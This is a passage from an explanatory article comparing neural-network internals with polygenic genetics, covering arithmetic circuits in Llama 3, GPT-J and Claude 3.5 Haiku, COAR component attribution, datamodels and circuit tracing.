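where A and B are constants. A network with room for 1,000 quanta and enough data for 1,000 learns only 500, while one with room for 1,000 and data for a million learns about 999. More data is therefore worth more to a larger model. The widely used Chinchilla law, by contrast, adds one term for model size to another for data, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount at every size.

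Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using repeated passes over datasets of 100 to 400 million tokens. Larger models benefited more from extra data, as the quanta formula predicts. SoftQ, a modified version of the formula with one more constant to control how abruptly one limit gives way to the other, fitted the results even better.

| Law | Constants fitted | Typical error, all results | Typical error when predicting the 400-million-token results |
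|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Their fitted curve implies an α of about 0.14, so halving the reducible loss would take about 130 times as many quanta. The figure of 4,200 is therefore specific to the Pythia measurement, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many skills an improvement in loss represents.

The good fit supports the idea that size and data limit the same underlying quantity, but it does not show that this quantity is a count of discrete skills. Xu and colleagues note that another group derived the same limiting behaviour from a theory of expressivity, the range of functions a network can represent. Power laws also follow from a rival account in which a network approximates a smooth function increasingly closely. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives both accounts from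 a single model of data, in which either a smooth structure or discrete clusters can dominate. Researchers cannot tell from average loss alone which of these describes language. They would have to identify the skills inside a trained network, as a later study tried to do by looking for the heuristics Llama 3 uses for arithmetic.

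## Arithmetic in Llama 3: many small rules that add up to an answer

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a family of language models that Meta released in 2024, gets about 95% of simple arithmetic problems right without writing out any intermediate steps. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that it combines many simple rules that each favour certain answers, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than using a general procedure, like the column method children learn at school, or memorising the answers. They looked for the separate contributions inside the network, whereas Michaud and colleagues could only infer that several skills contribute to a polygenic token.

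### Finding the circuit

The main example is "226 − 68 =", for which the right answer is 158. Llama 3 reads any whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so the prompt has four tokens and the answer has one. To find the components that matter, Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching, a form of ablation in which the replacement comes from another input:

1. Run the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and record the activation of every component.
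2. Run it on "226 − 68 =", but overwrite one component's activation with the recorded one.
3. Measure how far the probabilities shift from 158 towards 38, the answer to the other prompt.

If P is a probability before the change and P* the same probability afterwards, the component's effect is

½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

Suppose the change raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The two terms are 2 and 1, so the effect, which is their average, is 1.5.

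Nikankin and colleagues averaged the effects over 100 correctly answered prompts for each of the four basic operations. Few attention heads mattered, and the most general ones each copy one number or the operator to the final position. Most of the effect came from the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons in each layer. The answer seems to form in the MLPs of the second half of the network. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could recover the right answer only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

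The resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Multiplication was the hardest operation to isolate, needing 20 attention heads to reach 0.90, while the others needed six each to reach 0.96 or more. Faithfulness is based on the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a fully ablated one scores 0. If the right answer, 158, has a logit of 19 and 157 has a logit of 20, the ratio is still 0.95, although the model gives the wrong answer.

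In the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness when the researchers set all the other neurons in those layers to their average activation over arithmetic prompts. This averaging preserves anything the other neurons do on every arithmetic prompt, which may include a general push towards numbers. The 200 neurons in each layer therefore account only for differences between prompts, much as heritability concerns only differences between people.

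### One neuron, one rule

Each neuron in an MLP has a fixed output that raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. The neuron's activation scales this output, and the MLP adds up the scaled outputs of all its neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues mapped how strongly each important neuron responds to pairs of numbers between 0 and 300. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range, so it contributes to answers such as 158. They sorted the neurons into five kinds of rule.

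| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The middle digit of the result is 6 |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same, which favours 0 in subtraction |
| Several results | In division, the result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A few such rules can together single out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose one rule adds 1 to the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Then the logit of 158 rises by 3, and no other number's logit rises by more than 2.

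Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even. Their outputs often do not favour plausible answers and seem to supply information to later neurons. Nikankin and colleagues call the rules these neurons implement "indirect" and the rules that make the right answers more likely "direct". This resembles the distinction between peripheral and core genes.

An algorithm matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers) to at least one rule. If a rule covers k pairs of numbers, the algorithm takes the k pairs on which the neuron is most active and checks whether at least 60% of them fit the rule. For direct rules, it also considers how much the neuron's output favours the right answer. The test is lenient for broad rules and becomes stricter as rules get narrower. For example, half of all pairs have an even first number, so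 a neuron with random activations would score about 50% on that rule, close to the 60% threshold. The researchers chose the kinds of rule after looking at the activation patterns, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model.

### Switching the rules off

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues first removed all the neurons that matched a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts the rule covered, and by less on other prompts. The model still got most of the prompts the rule covered right because several other rules also favoured the right answer and some of the removed neurons had not been active on every prompt their rule covered.

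In a second experiment, they removed neurons whose rules applied to each particular prompt. For "226 − 68 =", these would include neurons for even first numbers and for results between 150 and 180. Removing them reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules did not apply. They used the right answer to choose the neurons, so it is unsurprising that removing the ones that favour 158 makes 158 less likely. But the experiment does show that one can use the labels to find the neurons that matter for a prompt without measuring what those neurons do on it.

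The same experiment worked on Pythia-6.9B, one of the models in the family Michaud and colleagues studied. At every training checkpoint tested, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy on previously correct prompts close to zero. The rules of the finished model appeared gradually, and at earlier checkpoints the ones already present accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules contributed. These results don't settle whether models learn such skills suddenly, because the checkpoints were 10,000 training steps apart and any one neuron could have acquired its rule abruptly between them.

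### Why some answers are wrong

If the rules explain how the model gets answers right, they should also explain its mistakes. The model answered 97% of additions correctly, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. Nikankin and colleagues considered two possible reasons for the errors. Too few rules might apply to a prompt, or the rules that apply might not raise the right answer's score enough.

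They compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more associated neurons on average, which counts against the first reason. To test the second, they added up what all the rule neurons contributed to the right answer's logit. The total was only slightly lower for the prompts the model got wrong.

Such a small difference in averages is of little use for predicting which answers will be wrong. One problem is that the total covers only the right answer, while the model outputs the number with the highest logit. If the right answer is 158 and the rules contribute 10 to its logit, the model is right when they contribute 9 to the logit for 168 and wrong when they contribute 11. Many rules that favour 158 also favour some wrong answers, which may be why having more rules did not help.

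The education score also predicts individual outcomes poorly, but for a different reason. Schooling depends on many things outside the genome, whereas the model's logits depend only on its weights and the prompt, and researchers can record every activation. The measure that predicts Llama 3's errors poorly is only a summary of the summed contributions to its logits. The full sum, including contributions to rival answers, would predict each error exactly.

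### How polygenic arithmetic is

Arithmetic in Llama 3 looks polygenic in that thousands of neurons contribute to each operation and most make little difference individually. But the contributing neurons are a small minority of the more than 200,000 neurons in the later layers. Researchers can match most of the contributing neurons to a rule, while geneticists do not know what most of the variants associated with height do.

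Urate is a closer comparison, but even there the known pathways accounted for at most about a third of the SNP-based heritability. In Llama 3, the neurons that stand out preserve nearly all of the measured performance. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because faithfulness is not a share of variance, but the contrast is large. Llama 3's arithmetic seems to have no equivalent of the omnigenic model's many peripheral genes.

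The count also depends on the unit being counted. If a few underlying quantities determine what thousands of neurons do, a short description of them would explain the computation better than a list of neurons. Two studies of addition found evidence of such quantities.

### Waves and clocks

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They treated the logits of all possible answers as a curve and used Fourier analysis to split it into waves. For 15 + 93, the five largest waves were enough to identify the answer, 108.

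Slow waves raise the scores of all numbers close to 108. Fast waves raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder. For example, a wave with a period of 2 favours every even number. The MLPs mostly supplied the slow waves and the attention layers the fast ones. Filtering slow waves out of the attention layers, or fast waves out of the MLPs, did not reduce accuracy. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

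In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found similar periods in three models with no extra training on arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. In their account, a model represents a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a generalised helix. The model then adds two numbers by adding their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each unit is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 6 + 9 = 15.

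The researchers worked out the steps in most detail for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Attention heads bring the two numbers to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 form the helix for their sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. To check that the model uses the helix, they ran the model on a prompt with a different first number and then inserted activations for the original number. The real activations raised the logit of the original answer by 8.3, compared with 7.2 for activations reconstructed from the helix alone.

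This account explains GPT-J's errors better than the bag of heuristics explains Llama 3's. GPT-J got 19.5% of two-digit additions wrong. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose four waves with the periods of the helix all have a height of 1 and peak at the right answer, 108.

| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Sum |
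|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 107 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 106 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 103 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The number 98 gets a much higher score than 107, because only the slowest wave distinguishes it from 108. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same pattern in GPT-J's real logits, which most often repeat every 10 numbers. The logits also tend to be lower for larger numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against the explanation the researchers considered first, that the model fails to carry a 1.

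Kantamneni and Tegmark's explanation is incomplete because they could not isolate the step in which the MLPs combine the two helices into one. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1-8B, a close relative of the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied. They think Llama probably uses a modified method, and that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

Much of the disagreement is about description. The rule "the result is even" is a wave with a period of 2, and "the result lies between 150 and 180" resembles the peak of a wave with a longer period. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the most important neurons, about 1% of the total, with fitted sums of waves and straight lines, and kept roughly 75% of the performance those neurons gave. A single formula can thus replace thousands of separate rules with a moderate loss of accuracy. But some of the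 rules in Llama 3 do not fit the four circles. Nikankin and colleagues report neurons that match remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, and the rule for two equal numbers has no obvious period.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A third account of addition comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers traced its computation using features, which are more readable units that stand in for the model's neurons. For 36 + 59, they found separate paths for the size of the answer and its last digit:

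1. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
3. Both paths raise the logit of 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

Suppressing the feature for the final 6 of 36 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91. If the model had added the remaining digit to itself, that would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the 91, since 6 + 6 should have given 92.

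The second step works like an entry in an addition table, and such intermediate steps have a mathematical reason. Suppose a simple neuron, active only when its total input is positive, receives f(a) from the first number and g(b) from the second, and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) are positive, and so is their sum. The same four terms also make up f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of those is positive too. The neuron is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and cannot detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The neurons in Llama 3 multiply two such totals, so the restriction does not apply to them in this form. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this design difference is why their account fits Llama less well.

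The entry for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic prompts, such as when the model predicts the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this entry with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Memorised answers to particular sums would not transfer to citations in this way.

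Claude's paths are more organised than a set of independent rules because each step depends on earlier ones. They are still partial rules, though, and hardly any feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

### A network that plays Othello

Researchers have also reported a bag of heuristics outside arithmetic, in Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if the new piece and one of the player's other pieces enclose a straight line of the opponent's pieces. There are 1,036 arrangements on the board that make some move legal.

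The 2024 blog post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports 610 neurons that each detect a group of these arrangements almost perfectly. Neurons in three of the layers covered 75% of all arrangements at that standard, and 91% at a looser one. In layers 3 to 6, removing one such neuron lowered the probability of the move it promotes by only 1.5% on average.

In the last layer, neurons of this kind suppress legal moves. Removing one raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%. The researchers suggest that this suppression helps the network spread its predictions evenly, since it learned from games of random legal moves. Another rule marks certain squares as the opponent's whenever they are occupied, even if the player owns them, and later layers correct the mistake. An effect size averaged over many boards would hide such cancellations, just as a GWAS effect can hide opposing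 effects on different core genes.

The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a compact algorithm. A comment on the post questions whether a compact algorithm and many local rules are alternatives. An ordinary program for finding legal moves checks one square after another in a loop. If a network does all the checks at once, it has many local rules and no loop. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. By that standard, addition in GPT-J comes closer to an algorithm than arithmetic in Llama 3 does, because the helix provides such a description for many of GPT-J's neurons.

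### Words, symbols and code

Nikankin and colleagues used only problems written in symbols. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems in symbols, Python code and words. Accuracy varied greatly with the format. The 8-billion-parameter model got 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

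Some of the important neurons were the same in all three formats, and the overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 in each layer. For problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, Naganna and colleagues copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

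They conclude that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment shows that the activations matter better than it rules out separate circuits. By the later layers, the activations from the successful run already favour the right answer, so copying them supplies that answer directly. The original failure could have started much earlier, for example when the model worked out which numbers in a word problem to add.

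The labels varied more across formats than the neurons did. On average, only 31% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, although the labels for any two formats overlapped considerably. A neuron's rule therefore depends partly on the prompts researchers use to identify it, just as a variant's effect size can depend on the population.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reduces this dependence by starting from the task. When comparing 2 kilometres with 900 metres, one possible rule uses only the numbers and another only the units. The researchers define such candidates before examining the network, include the correct method among them, and test which best predicts the model's answers. The same approach could test whether the bag of heuristics or the clock better predicts Llama 3's answers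 to the sums it gets wrong. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that the mechanism may depend on how a model's input splits numbers into tokens. Gemma 2, for example, receives each digit as a separate token, so it needs a way to combine digits, which Llama 3 doesn't need for numbers below 1,000.

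## Image classifiers: an additive score over network components

The closest counterpart to a polygenic score for neural networks is COAR ("component attribution via regression"), which Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) described in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They gave each component of a network a fixed score, then added up the scores to predict the network's output after they had switched off many components at once. They tested the method mainly on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the rule behind each important neuron in Llama 3, but neither COAR nor a polygenic score requires such rules.

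### A regression over damaged networks

COAR estimates how much every component of a trained network contributes to its answer for a single image:

1. Pick 5% or 10% of the components at random and set their weights to zero.
2. Run the damaged network on the image and record the margin, which is the logit of the right category minus the highest logit of any other category. The network's answer is right if the margin is positive.
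3. Repeat this tens of thousands of times, each time with a new random set of components.
4. Fit a linear regression to the results:

margin ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if component i is intact and 0 if it is off, and the coefficient wᵢ is the component's effect size. If b is 1 and a network has three filters with coefficients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3, the predicted margin is 1.6 when the network is intact and 1.3 when the first two filters are off.

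The sum has the same form as a polygenic score. Each image has its own coefficients, so an image corresponds to a trait and the damaged networks correspond to the population. Shah and colleagues applied the method to three networks, each trained on either CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, or ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Images | Network | Components | Off each time | Damaged networks |
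|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% (about 230) | 50,000 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% (about 1,140) | 100,000 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% (about 4,150) | 200,000 |

This problem is easier than a GWAS in one respect. The researchers switch off components at random, so the states of any two are practically uncorrelated. There is therefore no equivalent of linkage disequilibrium or ancestry, and each coefficient estimates an average causal effect, as a comparison of siblings does for genes.

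### How much the score explains

Shah and colleagues tested the coefficients by switching off new random sets of components and comparing the predicted margins with the actual ones. The correlation, averaged over test images, was 0.74 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.65 for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The best of four simpler methods, which switches off one component at a time and adds up the changes, reached 0.34 on ImageNet.

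Squaring these correlations gives the approximate share of variance explained: 55% for CIFAR-10, 42% for ImageNet, and 12% for the one-at-a-time method. The conversion is rough because the square of an average correlation is not the average of the squares.

The polygenic score for height explains a similar share, 40% to 45%, but some of the unexplained variation in height comes from the environment. A damaged network gives the same output every time it processes the same image, and the researchers know exactly which components are off, so any variation its additive score doesn't explain must come from interactions or from errors in the estimated coefficients. For CIFAR-10 the estimation errors are probably small, since the regression had about 22 damaged networks for each coefficient, and using a fifth of them lowered the correlation from about 0.70 to 0.65. Interactions between filters probably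 account for most of the unexplained 45%.

The failure of the one-at-a-time method also suggests that components interact. A filter's effect in the intact network is a poor guide to its average effect when 5% of the other filters are off. Without interactions, switching components off one at a time would give exactly the right coefficients, and the correlation would be 1.

### Few parts off at a time

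These results come from a range in which additive models tend to do well. When each part is off only 5% of the time, the formula given earlier gives an additive share of 97% for an outcome that needs both of two parts. The additive model fits these networks much less closely. The 55% for CIFAR-10 is about what the formula gives for an outcome that needs all of 11 parts, each off 10% of the time.

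Shah and colleagues estimated the CIFAR-10 coefficients with 10% of the filters turned off, then used them to predict the effect of larger ablations. The predictions became less accurate as more filters were turned off.

| Filters off | Correlation | Approximate variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.74 | 55% |
| 12.5% | 0.70 | 49% |
| 15% | 0.68 | 46% |

The decline is gradual over the narrow range tested. A much wider range would not have been useful, because switching off 15% of the filters already makes these networks much less accurate.

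The coefficients also depend on how many components were turned off during estimation. For the ResNet-50, coefficients estimated with 10% of the filters off predicted the effects of large ablations better than those estimated with 5% off, but the effects of small ones worse. A filter therefore has no single effect size, just as an allele's effect can differ between populations when genes interact.

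Halving the activations of the chosen CIFAR-10 filters instead of setting them to zero gave a better fit. The correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablations that affected between 1% and 40% of the filters. Small changes to a smooth function are nearly additive even if large ones are not. This may also help explain why additive models work in genetics, since most common variants slightly alter a gene's activity rather than disabling it.

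### Editing a network without understanding it

A score of this kind can still be useful for changing what a network does. For the edits in the table below, Shah and colleagues took 10 to 25 target images on which they wanted to change the network's answers, along with a set of reference images on which they did not. For each component they calculated

t = (m_T − m_R) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_R²/n_R)

where m is the component's average coefficient, s² is the variance of its coefficients, n is the number of images, and the subscripts T and R stand for target and reference. A strongly negative t means that the component lowers the margin on the target images compared with the reference images, so switching it off should help there. To make the network worse at something, they switched off the components with the highest t instead.

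| Aim | Components off | Accuracy on the affected images |
|---|---|---|
| Forget the category "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% → 20% |
| Recognise waterbirds photographed on land | 210 of 22,720 | 64% → 83% |
| Recognise blond men as blond | 26 of 22,720 | 47% → 85% |
| Ignore a blue square planted in the training data | 25 (about 1%) | 37% → 84% |
| Ignore misleading words written on objects | 300 of 82,944 | 54% → 86% |

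The edits were mostly well targeted. Making the network forget fences barely changed its accuracy on other categories, and also made it worse at recognising sketches of fences. The edit for blond men had a larger side effect. The network had learned to use gender as a shortcut for hair colour in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and it got blond men wrong more often than any other group. Improving its accuracy on them lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 5%, from an initial 96%, so the edited network made more than twice as many mistakes in total.

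The method could also correct individual errors. The ResNet-50 had labelled a ballpoint pen as a keyboard, and switching off three filters fixed this. A separate edit corrected each misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, and these edits lowered overall accuracy by a median of 0.2%.

None of these edits required knowing what a filter detects. In Madole and Harden's terms, the coefficients identify shallow causes. They are more useful for intervention than the weights in a polygenic score because they come from interventions on the same components. But the edits mainly test whether the components at the top of the list matter. They test the sum more weakly, since most edits involve fewer than 1% of the components.

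### What a coefficient leaves out

The margin is the logit of the correct category minus the highest logit among the other categories, so a filter with a positive coefficient may raise the first or lower the second. The highest-scoring wrong category can also change from one damaged network to the next. The eight filters for "chain-link fence" might detect wire mesh or suppress a similar category, and their coefficients would look the same in either case.

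A coefficient also combines direct and indirect effects, as a GWAS effect size does. A filter in an early layer influences the margin only through later filters, but the regression treats it the same way as a filter in the last layer. Most of the filters that corrected single errors were in the last few layers.

Shah and colleagues tried to work out what individual filters do by collecting the images on which each had its largest coefficients. Some collections had an obvious theme, such as purple flowers or watch faces. Others mixed unrelated images, so those filters probably have no single meaning. For the planted blue square, the evidence about mechanism came from a separate method rather than from the score. This method highlights the parts of an image a filter responds to, and its results suggested that the filters the researchers had switched off were sensitive to the square.

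The description is also long, at about 23 million numbers, because each of the 2,306 filters has a separate coefficient for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10.

### The same regression over training data

COAR adapts an earlier method that leaves out training examples instead of switching off components. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For each test image, they fitted a regression that uses the set of training images a network had seen to predict its margin on that test image. They call the fitted function a datamodel.

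The predictions correlated at more than 0.99 with the true margins for new random halves of the training images. This figure is not comparable with COAR's 0.74, because it pools all the test images, so knowing which images are easy would already give a high correlation. It also averages the outputs of 100 networks for each half, which removes most of the randomness of training. Still, the result is more surprising than COAR's in one way. Half of the training images are missing each time, so a sum can't fit just because few parts are missing.

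Datamodels also predicted the effect of removing chosen images, with a correlation of 0.96. Ilyas and colleagues used them to find the training images that each test image depends on most. For about half of the test images, removing around 200 training images (0.4% of the total) was enough to make newly trained networks give the wrong answer.

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) partly explained this success in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. They proved that if each part is present independently of the others, the error of the best additive model equals the combined weight of the terms involving two or more parts. This error should be small if networks trained on overlapping data behave alike. In a test on 1,000 images, these terms made up less than 10% of the total weight for almost half of the images, and the additive fit was worst for images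 the networks were undecided about.

That total is the average squared margin, not the variance. If an image has an average margin of 10 and a variance of 1, the total is 101, so interactions would make up less than 1% of it even if they produced all of the variance. The share attributed to interactions therefore tends to be small for images on which the networks are confident.

Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose a network recognises a test image only if it has seen more than half of a group of similar training images. With most of the group present, removing one image hardly changes the probability of a right answer, but removing many brings it close to zero. Saunshi and colleagues showed that removing a group can then have an exponentially larger effect than the sum of the individual effects. If the switch from wrong to right follows a smooth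 S-shaped curve, the effects on the logarithm of the odds add up exactly. The margin is a similar logarithmic measure, which probably helps both datamodels and COAR.

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is impractical for large models. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead calculated how a model's output would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example, by tracing the effect back through the whole training run. When they removed a random 1% of the data, their predictions had a rank correlation with the actual results of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The predictions were less accurate when they removed 20%, because the true relationship curves away from the method's linear approximation. Each test example takes as much computation as three to five training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched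 Metadifferentiation* (2026) addresses this by handling many test examples together.

Researchers have also used datamodels to choose training data for language models, as in *DsDm* (2024). Small models may be enough to estimate how training data affects larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared language models with 80 million and 760 million parameters and found that the choice of data affected them in consistent ways.

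### Component scores in language models

Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to two language models. When GPT-2 predicted the next token in short stories, the correlation was 0.89 with 1% of the components turned off and 0.83 with 5% off. When Phi-2 answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.58, respectively. GPT-2's score is an average over all the tokens in a story, which may hide interactions that affect only a few of them.

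*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested the additive assumption more directly by fitting a model that included interactions between attention heads in Llama 3.1-8B. The researchers switched off random sets of heads within groups of three layers and recorded accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the result in deeper layers. Accuracy stayed higher when the researchers used the interaction model to decide which heads to remove than when they used an additive regression. Some of the interactions may arise because the outcome was accuracy, which, like a probability, levels off at both ends.

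The number of components that matter seems to depend on the behaviour. In *Steer2Edit* (2026), editing a few attention heads was the most effective way to make a model refuse harmful requests, whereas its reasoning efficiency depended on many neurons across the MLPs.

The effects of single neurons may be too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, switched off neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06, but rankings of groups of 100 neurons had a correlation of 0.78. Geneticists pool rare variants in burden tests for a similar reason.

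Mishra also compared the effect of switching off each of 50 such groups with the sum of its members' separate effects. The two had opposite signs in 90% of the groups, which Mishra attributes to effects cancelling each other out. The evidence for this is weak. The typical effect of one neuron was a quarter of the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect, so the sum of 100 such measurements may be mostly rounding error.

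The choice of output can matter as much as the choice of component. The method in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) scores attention heads to decide which parts of a model to cut. Mishra found that scoring heads by their effect on the final answer works badly when the model has already written out its reasoning, because the model then only has to copy the answer. Pruning with these scores left two small models 28 and 32 percentage points less accurate than pruning with scores based on the reasoning itself.

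*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns only a ranking of components instead of an additive score. The method repeatedly picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-ranked components, replaces the activations of the others with those from a different prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. It came first on a public benchmark for locating circuits, scoring 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The ranking shows which components to keep for a circuit of a given size, but it does not predict the effect of an arbitrary combination of components. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account would require testing every subset of components, and 30 components have more than a billion subsets.

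A single score per component can understate the effect of backup components. Suppose an attention head does nothing until another head is turned off, and then replaces it completely. If the main head is off in 5% of the damaged networks, an additive regression gives the backup a coefficient of only 5% of its full effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for such heads by comparing each head's effect before and after the main ones were removed. It ranked a backup head above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

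## Claude 3.5 Haiku: circuit tracing and the part left unexplained

COAR's coefficients measure how strongly each component affects an output, but not the steps in between. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is meant to recover those steps for one prompt at a time. The parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku were found with this method. It also records what it leaves unexplained, which can be compared directly with missing heritability.

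### Features in place of neurons

Many neurons in language models respond to several things that seem unrelated, so a diagram of neurons is hard to read. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, tried to get around this by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the original model's MLPs. Its units are the features:

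1. Each feature reads the model's internal state at one layer and becomes active if the total it computes exceeds a threshold.
2. An active feature adds its own fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the predicted output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one.
3. Training reduces the gap between the predicted and the real MLP outputs, and also penalises the transcoder for having many features active at once.

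The sparsity penalty keeps explanations short. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active per token. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts that activate it and the output tokens it makes more likely.

A replacement model substitutes the features for the MLPs and keeps the original attention heads. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer language model. With 10 million features, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The reconstruction error, roughly the share of the MLPs' output that the features fail to reproduce, was 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

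To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the missing part back. If one number in an MLP's output is 5 and the features supply 4, an error term supplies the remaining 1. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on that prompt. The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the input to each feature is a plain sum:

input = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + error terms

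Here each a is the activation of an earlier feature and each w is the strength of its connection. For example, a feature that favours the word "Austin" might receive input from two earlier features, one with a = 2 and w = 1.5, and the other with a = 4 and w = 0.5. These contribute 3 and 2. If the error terms add 1, the total input is 6, and the features account for five sixths of it.

An attribution graph shows all these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the possible answers. Each arrow between two nodes represents one term in a sum. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the graph does not explain where the errors come from.

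### From Dallas to Austin

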